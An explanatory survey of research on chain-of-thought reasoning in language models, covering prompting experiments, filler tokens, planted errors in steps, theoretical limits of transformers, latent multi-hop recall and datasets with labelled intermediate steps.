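Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 56.9% when they also showed the steps. The steps made no difference on one-step problems, where PaLM scored 94.1% with either prompt, but they raised its score on a set of multi-step problems from 42.2% to 94.7%. The gain also depended on the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM did slightly worse on GSM8K with steps than without, and Wei and colleagues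 found that small models tended to write fluent but illogical steps.

Wei and colleagues also had a calculator redo the arithmetic in the chains of thought. This raised PaLM's score on GSM8K only from 56.9% to 58.6%, so most of its remaining mistakes were in deciding what to calculate. The most famous result about chains of thought is therefore much more about understanding word problems and planning how to solve them than about arithmetic.

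### "Let's think step by step"

A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples weren't necessary. They added the words "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K and on MultiArith, a set of easier multi-step problems.

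| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

"Let's think step by step" contains no information about how to solve a problem, so the model must already have had most of the ability it needed. The exact wording still mattered a lot. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy, "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly less than no phrase at all.

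### Why steps might help

Written steps could help by storing results for later passes to read. Nye and colleagues point out that writing a number down also makes it exact. A value in a hidden state may be slightly off, but once it is written as 3, the model reads exactly 3 in later passes, so small errors don't build up.

Another possibility is that steps simply buy computation, since every extra token means another pass, whatever the token happens to be.

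A prompt that calls for steps may also cue a model to write text like the many worked solutions in its training data, and such text more often ends in a right answer.

These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions. If storage matters, a wrong number in the steps should lead to a wrong answer. If computation is all that matters, meaningless tokens should work as well as real steps. If the prompt is only a cue, writing the steps after the answer should work about as well as writing them before it.

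### Dots, bare equations and late explanations

Wei and colleagues tested these possibilities by changing the worked examples. In one version, the examples had only an equation before the answer. In another, they had a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. In a third, the steps came after the answer. The table shows the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems.

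| What the examples contained | GSM8K | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 |

The model did no better when it wrote the steps after the answer, although its prompt contained the same worked solutions. So the model has to write the steps before the answer, when they can still affect it, and the cue from the worked solutions is not enough by itself.

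The dots didn't help either, which suggests that extra computation isn't the whole explanation. But the test is weak. An equation has few characters, so the dots gave the model fewer forward passes than a full chain of thought would, and LaMDA hadn't been trained to use them.

Equations helped on the easier problems but not on GSM8K, and one example suggests why. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a table-tennis session and 25% more in the next 20. Asked for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, mixing up the minutes and the points. (The equation comes to 9, which by luck is the right answer.) When it wrote sentences, it worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period and then added 4. The words seem to have helped it keep track of what each number referred to.

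### Worked examples with bad reasoning

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) tested whether examples with wrong steps teach a model to reason wrongly. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct solution is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid solution adds the sister's 10 extra chocolates to 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

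With examples like this, a version of GPT-3 scored 39.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with no steps. Wang and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance, but that includes the 15.4% the model scored without any steps. Examples like this kept about 73% of the gain that valid examples produced over no steps.

The model did not imitate the invalid steps in the examples. When it got a new problem right, its own steps were almost always sound, so this result does not show that models can do without correct steps. Evidently, the examples prompted the model to write out steps, and it had learned which steps to write during training.

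The model did need examples whose steps were about the question. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers and the wording with ones from unrelated problems, the score fell to 11.0%, below the score with no steps. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example shares much of its wording with the new question, newer reasoning models often copy its steps, and sometimes its conclusion, although the two problems need different methods.

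### Can a model think in dots?

Wei's dots failed, but *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a network can use meaningless tokens. The network was tiny, with four layers and 34 million parameters. Its task was to decide whether a list of numbers contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every column. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10.

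The network's accuracy on lists of 12 numbers was 66%, close to guessing, when it answered at once, and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. It can use each dot to add one pair of numbers in its hidden states, and a later layer can then check whether a third number completes any of the pairs. Accuracy fell when Pfau and colleagues removed some of the dots.

Learning to do this took special training. Half of the training examples spelled out the sum of every pair, so the network saw a solution in which no step depends on another. Training on dots alone left it no better than answering at once. So did training on more natural solutions, in which each step builds on the last. The dots of one layer all do their work side by side, so they can't replace a chain in which the model needs one result before it can start on the next. (There is also a formal reason why written steps add power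 that dots do not.)

Pfau and colleagues thought that the commercial models of 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler dots, and earlier tests of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had found no gain. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) has since found gains in two larger models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (a trillion), without any special training. The prompt included five solved examples, which also contained filler. On one task, a short chain of equations such as finding 3*y* − 79 when *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%.

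Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally on the task where the team compared them most closely, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model did not yet have the question. The effect also varies by task and model. DeepSeek V3 gained only three points when recalling two facts and adding them, and a large Qwen model gained nothing on addition.

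So extra computation can help without any readable steps, and Wei's negative result does not hold for every large model. Filler still doesn't seem to work the way written steps do. Brauer and colleagues decoded intermediate results from DeepSeek V3's hidden states. With dots, these results were spread over the filler and appeared in the same order of layers as in a direct answer. With a chain of thought, each result appeared just before the model wrote it.

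### Planting errors in the steps

Changing the written results is another way to test whether a model relies on them. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. They corrupted the beginning in five ways, using 100 problems for each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an uncorrupted beginning.

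| Corruption | Ministral 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | Average of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong calculation | −58 | −35 | −7 | −18.0 |
| A change of units | −33 | −7 | −8 | −8.6 |
| A false claim credited to the problem's author | −7 | −17 | 0 | −2.8 |
| Missing steps | −15 | −3 | 0 | −2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | −6 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 |

Wrong calculations hurt small models far more than large ones. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points, nearly as many as Ministral 3B, while the largest models lost 8 at most. In one problem, the supplied steps said that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. The storage explanation predicts this error, since the model took the written number and continued from it.

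Given a solution in which 40 − 7 = 89, Gemini 3 Flash labelled the result a typo and used 33. A model that does this is checking the steps as well as reading them. After a wrong calculation, Ministral 3B still reached the right answer in 22% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 99%. These rates bear on the argument by Dziri and colleagues that long solutions must fail because a model almost never recovers from a wrong step. However, recovery is easier here than in a long multiplication, because the problems are short and the mistakes often glaring.

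The smaller effects are harder to interpret. Many questions don't say which unit the answer should be in, so a model that gives the right time in seconds may be marked wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5, for one, wrote the missing steps back in, so the small loss from missing steps doesn't show that models can do without them. The models were also finishing solutions they hadn't written, which they may rely on more or less than their own.

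### The price of one multiplication

Reasoning models no longer need a chain-of-thought prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) reports that responses grew longer as accuracy rose during the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. But it also reports that each problem had a "sweet spot" for the length of the chain, beyond which DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell. Some of those chains may have been long because the attempt was already going wrong, but the result doesn't fit the idea that every extra token is useful computation.

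Models depend on written steps much more for some operations than for others. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested eight leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, on bare calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits. Models that wrote little or no reasoning were excellent at addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Reasoning models did much better at these, but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on a single hard calculation. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use a calculator but could not check whether the closed models used one anyway, so the true scores may be lower.

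Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by the school method takes 225 single-digit products, and a person would write fewer than 300 digits. The models therefore need to write out their work where a person would, but they need to write far more.

Kreitner and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why multiplication might be harder in one pass. A model that represents numbers as positions on circles can add them one circle at a time, but multiplying them requires information from many circles at once. They prove this for an idealised code, but other researchers have found similar circles in Llama and GPT-J, so it is plausibly part of the explanation.

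### Does a gain from steps make a model human-like?

A large gain from prompting shows that a model's direct answers understate what it can do. Tests that allow only a direct answer are flawed in the same way as a test of long multiplication that doesn't allow students to use paper. This weakens the sceptics' case wherever it rests on such tests.

The gain is weaker evidence about whether the model works as a person does. Any system that can hold only a little at once, and can reread what it has written, would benefit from writing things down, whatever its method. People also do better with paper, partly because they no longer have to remember interim results. The success of invalid examples doesn't clearly separate the model from people either. Someone who already knew arithmetic might look at the muddled solution about Leah's chocolates, ignore the reasoning and take the hint to show their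 work. None of these studies tested people on the same prompts.

The steps look like school arithmetic, but models learned to write them from text by people who were taught arithmetic at school. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

A gain from writing out steps is also informative only on problems the model can't answer directly. LaMDA gained nothing from steps written after the answer, so on those problems it needed to write them first. When a newer model can solve a problem with or without steps, the gain is close to zero however much it writes, as Vankov and colleagues found when they removed gpt-oss-120b's chain of thought. We then can't tell from the score whether the model used the steps it wrote.

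## How much a model can compute before it writes anything

When a model answers without writing out any steps, it has to do all the computation in its hidden states. Theorists have proved a limit on how much it can compute this way, which is the sceptics' strongest example of a built-in limit. But the proof concerns problems of unlimited size, and most of the sums people give to models are short, so researchers have to test models to find out how well they do on those.

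### A fixed number of rounds

A person given five cups in a row and a written list of shuffles, each giving the new position of every cup, can find the final arrangement by working down the list. A model also receives the whole list, but it has only a fixed number of layers in which to combine the shuffles. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, so the longest chain of dependent operations depends on the number of layers and is no longer for ten thousand shuffles than for ten.

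To make this precise, theorists compare transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, with circuits built from simple gates. Each gate takes in zeros and ones and computes AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY (which gives 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1). The class TC⁰ contains the problems such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input's length, but no faster than some fixed power of it. Roughly speaking, a large enough crowd could solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, with everyone in a round working at the same time.

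Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that circuits of this kind can simulate a transformer that answers directly, so it can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They suggest that the limit comes from the same parallelism that lets developers train transformers on enormous amounts of text, and that any equally parallel design would have a similar limit.

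Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this to arithmetic in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. One task was to evaluate expressions with brackets, such as (2 + 3) × (4 − (1 + 5)), using remainders after division by a fixed prime number. With the prime 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. The numbers never get large, so any difficulty comes from the nesting of the brackets. Feng and colleagues proved that for any fixed number of layers, there is some length at which no transformer of that depth can correctly evaluate every expression, unless its width grows faster than any fixed power of the length. They proved the same for solving systems of linear equations.

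These results depend on a conjecture that most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Feng and colleagues assume that TC⁰ differs from NC¹, a class whose circuits may get slightly deeper as the input grows. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nobody knows whether TC⁰ even differs from the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

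### How writing lifts the limit

Each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so the next pass can use a result the model has already computed. The longest chain of dependent operations therefore grows with the number of written tokens. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with only five layers can evaluate bracketed expressions of any length if it writes out each simplification in turn. Four layers are enough for linear equations.

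How much a model gains depends on how much it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for an input of *n* tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most the problems that need very little memory (about log *n*) |
| About *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once, including the five cups |
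| Up to any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log *n* is about 10, so a few written steps add little on problems of this kind. The positive results in the last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to the standard design.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can run any circuit with *T* gates by writing the output of one gate at each step. Attention fetches the two earlier values that the next gate needs, and the MLP combines them, so *T* written steps are enough. A row of dots can't lift the limit because it carries no such values back to the bottom layer. The paper also proves a stricter limit for networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits. On long enough inputs, these networks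 can't even tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even without writing intermediate steps.

Li and colleagues then trained small networks on several tasks, including the five-cups problem. The networks solved that problem with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing one position out of five.

Written steps also give a network more information to learn from, which could have explained the gain. Li and colleagues therefore trained some networks to produce the correct partial results without letting them use those results as input. These networks did better than networks trained on answers alone, but on the cups task only the networks that could use their own written steps as input did well. So the gain on this task came mainly from reusing the written results.

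### Short problems and long products

The theorems apply to inputs of unlimited length, and a network can still solve surprisingly long problems. For example, it can combine shuffles in pairs, so that eight become four, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of seven. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate that 32 layers, as in many small models, are enough to solve problems like the one with the cups for inputs of up to 107 tokens. With 80 layers, the length rises to about 440,000 tokens, which implies that it doubles with every four extra layers.

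The problem "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" is therefore far below the limit, as are most school problems. If a model fails at one of them without written steps, the theorems don't explain why.

The limits on what a transformer can compute in one pass don't explain the failures at long multiplication either. Li and colleagues note that multiplying two numbers of any length is a problem in TC⁰, so a transformer of fixed depth could in principle do it in one pass, given enough width and suitable weights. Training may not find those weights, however. Dziri and colleagues could not train GPT-3 to multiply numbers larger than those it had practised.

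The structure of a product may explain why training on answers alone so rarely finds a way to compute one. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the units digit depends on one product of two digits, while the thousands digit depends on four such products plus a carry that can depend on six more. A network that gets seven of those ten products right will still usually get the thousands digit wrong, so training has little partial success to build on. This is consistent with GPT-3 having learned shortcuts for the first and last digits.

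If this explanation is right, a model should learn better when training also rewards partial results. Li and colleagues trained small networks with partial results as targets, and the networks did become more accurate, though on other tasks. A model could also be trained with written steps that are gradually removed, so that it does a little more of the work in its hidden states at each stage. Deng, Choi and Shieber described such a method in 2024, and Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) mention it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* as one way for a model to reason without generating a chain. If a model learned long multiplication this way, it would show that the obstacle had been the training and not the number of layers.

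### The unwritten country

Much of the research on direct answers uses facts instead of sums. To complete "The capital of the country where Kyoto is", a person might think of Japan and then of Tokyo. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Japan the bridge entity. As with B = 5 in the equations for A and B, the answer depends on something that neither the question nor the answer mentions.

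A correct answer doesn't prove that the model used Japan as an intermediate step. Kyoto and Tokyo often appear together in text, so the model could have gone straight from one to the other. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, therefore looked for such intermediate steps, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether a prompt that referred indirectly to Stevie Wonder made the model recall him more strongly in its hidden states, and whether stronger recall made the model use its stored information about his mother.

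For some types of question, the study found both hops in more than 80% of prompts, but on average the evidence was strong only for the first hop. Larger models found the bridge more often (the first hop) but did not make more use of it (the second).

One explanation, given in *Hopping Too Late* (2024), is that the model starts the second hop too late. For example, it may hold the fact that Tokyo is the capital of Japan in its middle layers. If "Japan" emerges only after those layers, the model can't go back to look up the capital. Researchers tested this by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer of the same model. This gave the model another chance at the second hop and improved its answers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly summarizes earlier work as showing that later layers often fail to use a bridge the model has correctly recalled.

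How a model learned the facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models, including GPT-4o, by training them on invented facts, so that they could not have memorised the combined answer. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other real. They can therefore do some two-hop reasoning without writing, but knowing both facts does not guarantee it.

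### Answers that appear before their bridges

In the simplest picture of multi-hop reasoning, the model completes the hops in order through its layers, so each bridge entity appears before anything that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They used only questions for which the model knew each separate fact and answered the full question correctly. They inserted hidden states from each layer into an unrelated prompt and looked at which entity the model then named.

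The entities became readable in the expected order for two-hop questions, but not for four-hop questions in Llama. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, both at the end of the name the question starts from and at the end of the whole question.

| Where they looked | First bridge | Second bridge | Third bridge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the starting name | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
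| End of the question | 19.4 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 4.2 |

At the end of the question, the order is completely reversed, and the answer appears there slightly earlier than the first bridge appears at the starting name. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including some that belong to later hops, and that attention in the deeper layers then selects among them. Disrupting the early recall made the correct answer less probable, so this recall seems to influence the answer.

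The evidence is weaker for GPT-J. Only 42 four-hop questions were suitable for testing it, and the answer first became readable around layer 9.5, well after the first bridge became readable at the starting name, around layer 5.4. The method is also noisy in the early layers, although the Llama result held when Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful readings.

An answer that appears before the intermediate facts needed to reach it looks more like an association than a calculation, which fits Kambhampati's idea of approximate retrieval. This may not carry over to arithmetic, because a model can associate a film's name directly with its director's country but has no such associations for the values in a new set of equations.

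Liu and colleagues' question counts also show how often a model can recall every fact separately but can't combine them. When Llama 3 8B could recall all the separate facts, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. For GPT-J, the figures were 44%, 27% and 19%.

### How far recent models get

Larger and newer models do better. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (January 2026) tests models on questions designed to make guessing and shortcuts difficult. Many of the questions have a number as an intermediate step. To answer "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", for example, the model must recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. The table shows the percentage of correct direct answers.

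| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |

Opus 4 and Gemini got their scores with filler tokens. Without them, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. No model did much better than chance on four hops.

Compounding errors alone would not produce such a steep drop. If Gemini had the same, independent chance of getting each hop right, a score of 60% on two hops would mean about 77% per hop, and it would have got about 46% of three-hop questions and 36% of four-hop questions right. Running out of layers could explain the steeper drop, but the longer questions may also contain harder facts.

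Another pair of tests supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168) in all 128 attempts. That question had been public since 2023, so it could have been in their training data, but they also got 89% and 86% of similar new questions right. A model can recall the two numbers at the same time and then add them. When the models were asked instead for the element whose atomic number was the sum of two such numbers, the scores fell to 36% for Gemini and 7% for Opus 4.5. That version adds one more lookup, which can't begin until the model has the sum.

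The limit on the number of steps varies, however, and evidently a model can do more of them when each is easier. Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table of the relevant facts for each hop, so that it only had to match entries rather than recall them. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

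Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply and marked any response that contained reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt acknowledges a small chance that some reasoning went undetected. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

### Moving hidden states into a direct answer

In some 2026 experiments, researchers took something from a run with a chain of thought and put it into a run in which the model had to answer directly. If the model then answers correctly, the transfer must have supplied something the direct run lacked. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Llama 3.1 8B in three such studies.

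| What the researchers changed | Direct answer | After the change | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied in one hidden state, the best of all they tried (GSM8K) | 8.7 | 99.5 | 84.6 |
| Rotated one hidden state in a direction found for that question (25 tasks) | 46 | 85 | 69 |
| Strengthened one or a few features, the same for every question (GSM8K) | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |

The 99.5% figure comes from Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They copied the hidden state of one token from the chain of thought into the end of the direct prompt, and tried every token in about half of the layers. That can mean thousands of attempts per problem, and they counted a problem as solved if any attempt gave the right answer. Most attempts failed, though about a third succeeded in the best layer. When they replaced the successful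 hidden states with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still worked, so part of the effect comes just from disturbing the model.

Copied states from tokens such as the 13 in "16 − 3 = 13" succeeded 19% of the time in Llama, compared with 42% for states from verbs. If the copied states worked by carrying intermediate results, those from tokens like the 13 should have worked best. States from early in the chain also worked better than later ones, which should contain more of the solution. The direct run often wrote out steps anyway, and when it gave only a short answer, it was rarely right.

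Mehrafarin and Konstas sorted the hidden states of each chain of thought by whether copying them in had worked. For each question, they averaged the successful states, subtracted half the average of the failed ones, and turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. The model was then more accurate than with the chain of thought, and it wrote 19 tokens on average instead of 197.

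But finding the direction requires the correct answer, because the researchers used it to sort the states. On multiple-choice questions, the direction may simply point toward the right option. Using an average direction for a whole task didn't improve results, and neither did trying to predict the direction from the prompt. On arithmetic, the model still wrote steps, but shorter ones, using 39 tokens instead of 179 on a typical GSM8K problem.

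*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the answer to each question. The researchers looked for features that were more active when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, chose the most effective ones on training problems, and strengthened them only as the model began its reply. On new problems, Llama's accuracy tripled, but its replies grew from 17 tokens to 83. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change did not help Llama 3.1 8B, though a chain of thought didn't help it there either.

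On arithmetic, these changes mostly made a model start writing out a long solution, despite an instruction in the prompt not to. None of them made it work out a long solution silently. The models could already solve problems in writing, as Kojima and colleagues had found with "Let's think step by step", and a small change to the hidden states was enough to make them do so.

### Adding depth without adding text

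If depth is the limit, developers can also use a looped transformer, which runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This adds depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that about log *n* repetitions are enough to solve problems like the five cups of length *n*, whereas the number of written steps has to grow faster than log *n*.

Continuous-thought models, such as Coconut, work through a chain of steps, but at each step they feed their final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. They don't have to reduce thousands of numbers to a single token each time, but they lose the exactness that comes from writing a value down. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, with no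 more loops than the chain has steps.

People can't read these extra steps. A 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposes measuring a model's opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation it can carry out without passing through something a person can interpret, such as a written token. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers keeps this chain short, but loops and continuous thoughts can lengthen it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* defines the measure more specifically, so that AI companies could report how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

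## Problems whose intermediate values are known

When a model works out an answer in its hidden states, there is no written work to check, and we can't tell from the answer alone which method it used. For example, a solver can work out 5 − (2 + 3) by adding the numbers in the bracket to get 5, then subtracting that from the first 5 to get 0. It can also keep a running total and subtract each number in turn, going from 5 to 3 to 0. Both methods give the correct answer to every problem of this kind, and they differ only in their intermediate values.

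| After reading | 5 | 2 | 3 | Closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket first | 5 | 2, with the 5 set aside | 5, with the first 5 set aside | 0 |
| Running total | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Researchers who know these values in advance can look for them inside a network. This sum would be a poor choice, because the 5 and the 3 are also in the question. If a 3 turned up in the hidden states, it might be the running total or just a number the network had read. A better choice is 9 − (2 + 4), where the bracket comes to 6 and the running total passes through 7, because neither number is in the question.

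### Telling two strategies apart

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema used known intermediate values to find out how a small network solved bracketed sums. The network was a gated recurrent unit, an older type that reads one symbol at a time and stores all the information it retains in a single hidden state, here only 15 numbers long. They trained it on 15,000 expressions that add and subtract whole numbers from −10 to 10, and tested it on expressions with up to nine numbers.

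Researchers considered two strategies for solving arithmetic expressions, working bracket by bracket and keeping a running total. For each strategy, they wrote out the value a solver should hold after every symbol. After reading the 3 in (5 − (2 − 3)) + 7, for example, a solver using the first strategy holds −1, and one using the second holds 6. The researchers then trained simple probes to predict these values from a network's hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the running totals but only 0.52 with the bracket values.

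A solver that keeps a running total must also remember whether to add or subtract the next number. In 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2), the minus sign in front of the outer bracket means the solver has to add the 2. A probe could also predict from the hidden states whether to add or subtract, with 93% accuracy on nine-number expressions.

The match was not exact. The probe's readings changed gradually from one value to the next where a running total would jump, and they were inaccurate for expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as 5 − (2 + (3 − 1)). The network's answers were also much worse on these expressions, so it may have had no sound method for them. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly followed the running-total strategy. An experiment like this can only rank the strategies that researchers have thought of, and a language model can use more strategies than this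 network, since each token can draw on the hidden states of all earlier tokens.

### Problems that come with their solutions

To test a language model this way, researchers need problems whose intermediate values, or step labels, are known. The most reliable labels come from programs that create a problem and its solution together. Kudo and colleagues used this method with equations like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3".

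*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami and colleagues, 2024) does this for word problems. Its program first builds a proof as a tree of statements. For example, if Lucy has 5 apples and Isabella has 3 more than Lucy, then Isabella has 8, which can be a premise for the next step. Templates then turn the given facts into the text of the problem, and turn the statements that follow from them into the written solution. The program can always make new problems that a model can't have seen in training.

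The experimenters also control how hard each problem is. They can make the proof deeper (more steps in a row) or wider (more facts to combine), or reorder the sentences without changing the proof. Accuracy fell as proofs grew deeper and wider. On the hardest set, two early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, solved 5% and 11% of the problems.

In formal mathematics, a computer can check each step of a proof. *ProofGap* (2026) breaks textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 steps, each of which a model has to prove. This can show exactly which steps a model fails to prove. But a step in a proof is usually a statement, not a number, so a researcher has less to look for in the model's hidden states.

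### Written solutions

Generated problems tend to sound alike. For GSM8K, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, instead had people write both the problems and the solutions, and they estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The solution contains three calculations, each marked with double angle brackets: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 12 × 8 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. The brackets let a program extract the intermediate values 8 and 96 without parsing the surrounding sentences.

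The marked calculations are mostly trustworthy. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes recomputing all of them by machine and checking that the results were close to the values in the data. However, Cobbe and colleagues added the marks automatically, and their procedure missed some lines.

### Human verdicts on a model's steps

People can also judge the steps that a model writes. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label each step of GPT-4's solutions to competition-style problems as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but misleading or unhelpful. One problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. A correct solution reaches 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and then *x* = 14. If the model wrote *x* = 7 instead, that step would be labeled negative, but the earlier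 steps could still be labeled positive.

The resulting data set, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labels stop at the first wrong step, partly to make feedback on steps easier to compare with feedback on whole solutions. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators similarly look for the first significant error, and every step from there on counts as incorrect. ProcessBench, a test set from 2024, requires models to find the earliest wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none.

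PRM800K also provides some evidence that checking final answers misses bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues trained small models to grade solutions, using three kinds of feedback on the same solutions. Graders trained on a verdict for each step did best, followed by those trained on a single verdict for the whole solution, then those trained only on whether the final answer was right. The researchers attribute the gap between the last two to solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning.

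Human verdicts are expensive, and *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that the 800,000 labels cover only 12,000 problems. Its method has a model check each step several times and combines the verdicts, which requires neither human labels nor known answers. Labels made this way will contain whatever mistakes the checking model tends to repeat. Both human and automatic verdicts apply to the text a model wrote, so they can't directly show what it computed when it wrote nothing.

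### Questions split into parts

A fourth kind of label comes from splitting a hard question into easier ones. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built OmanicBench, a set of 967 four-hop questions, each with at least one hop that involves mathematics. One question asks which party in the home country of whoever wrote the play *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many ways a committee of 3 can be chosen from 7 candidates. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

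Ten annotators spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidate questions, about 15 minutes each, and rejected 205 of them. They verified each sub-answer against Wikipedia, redid the calculations and checked that the hops depended on one another.

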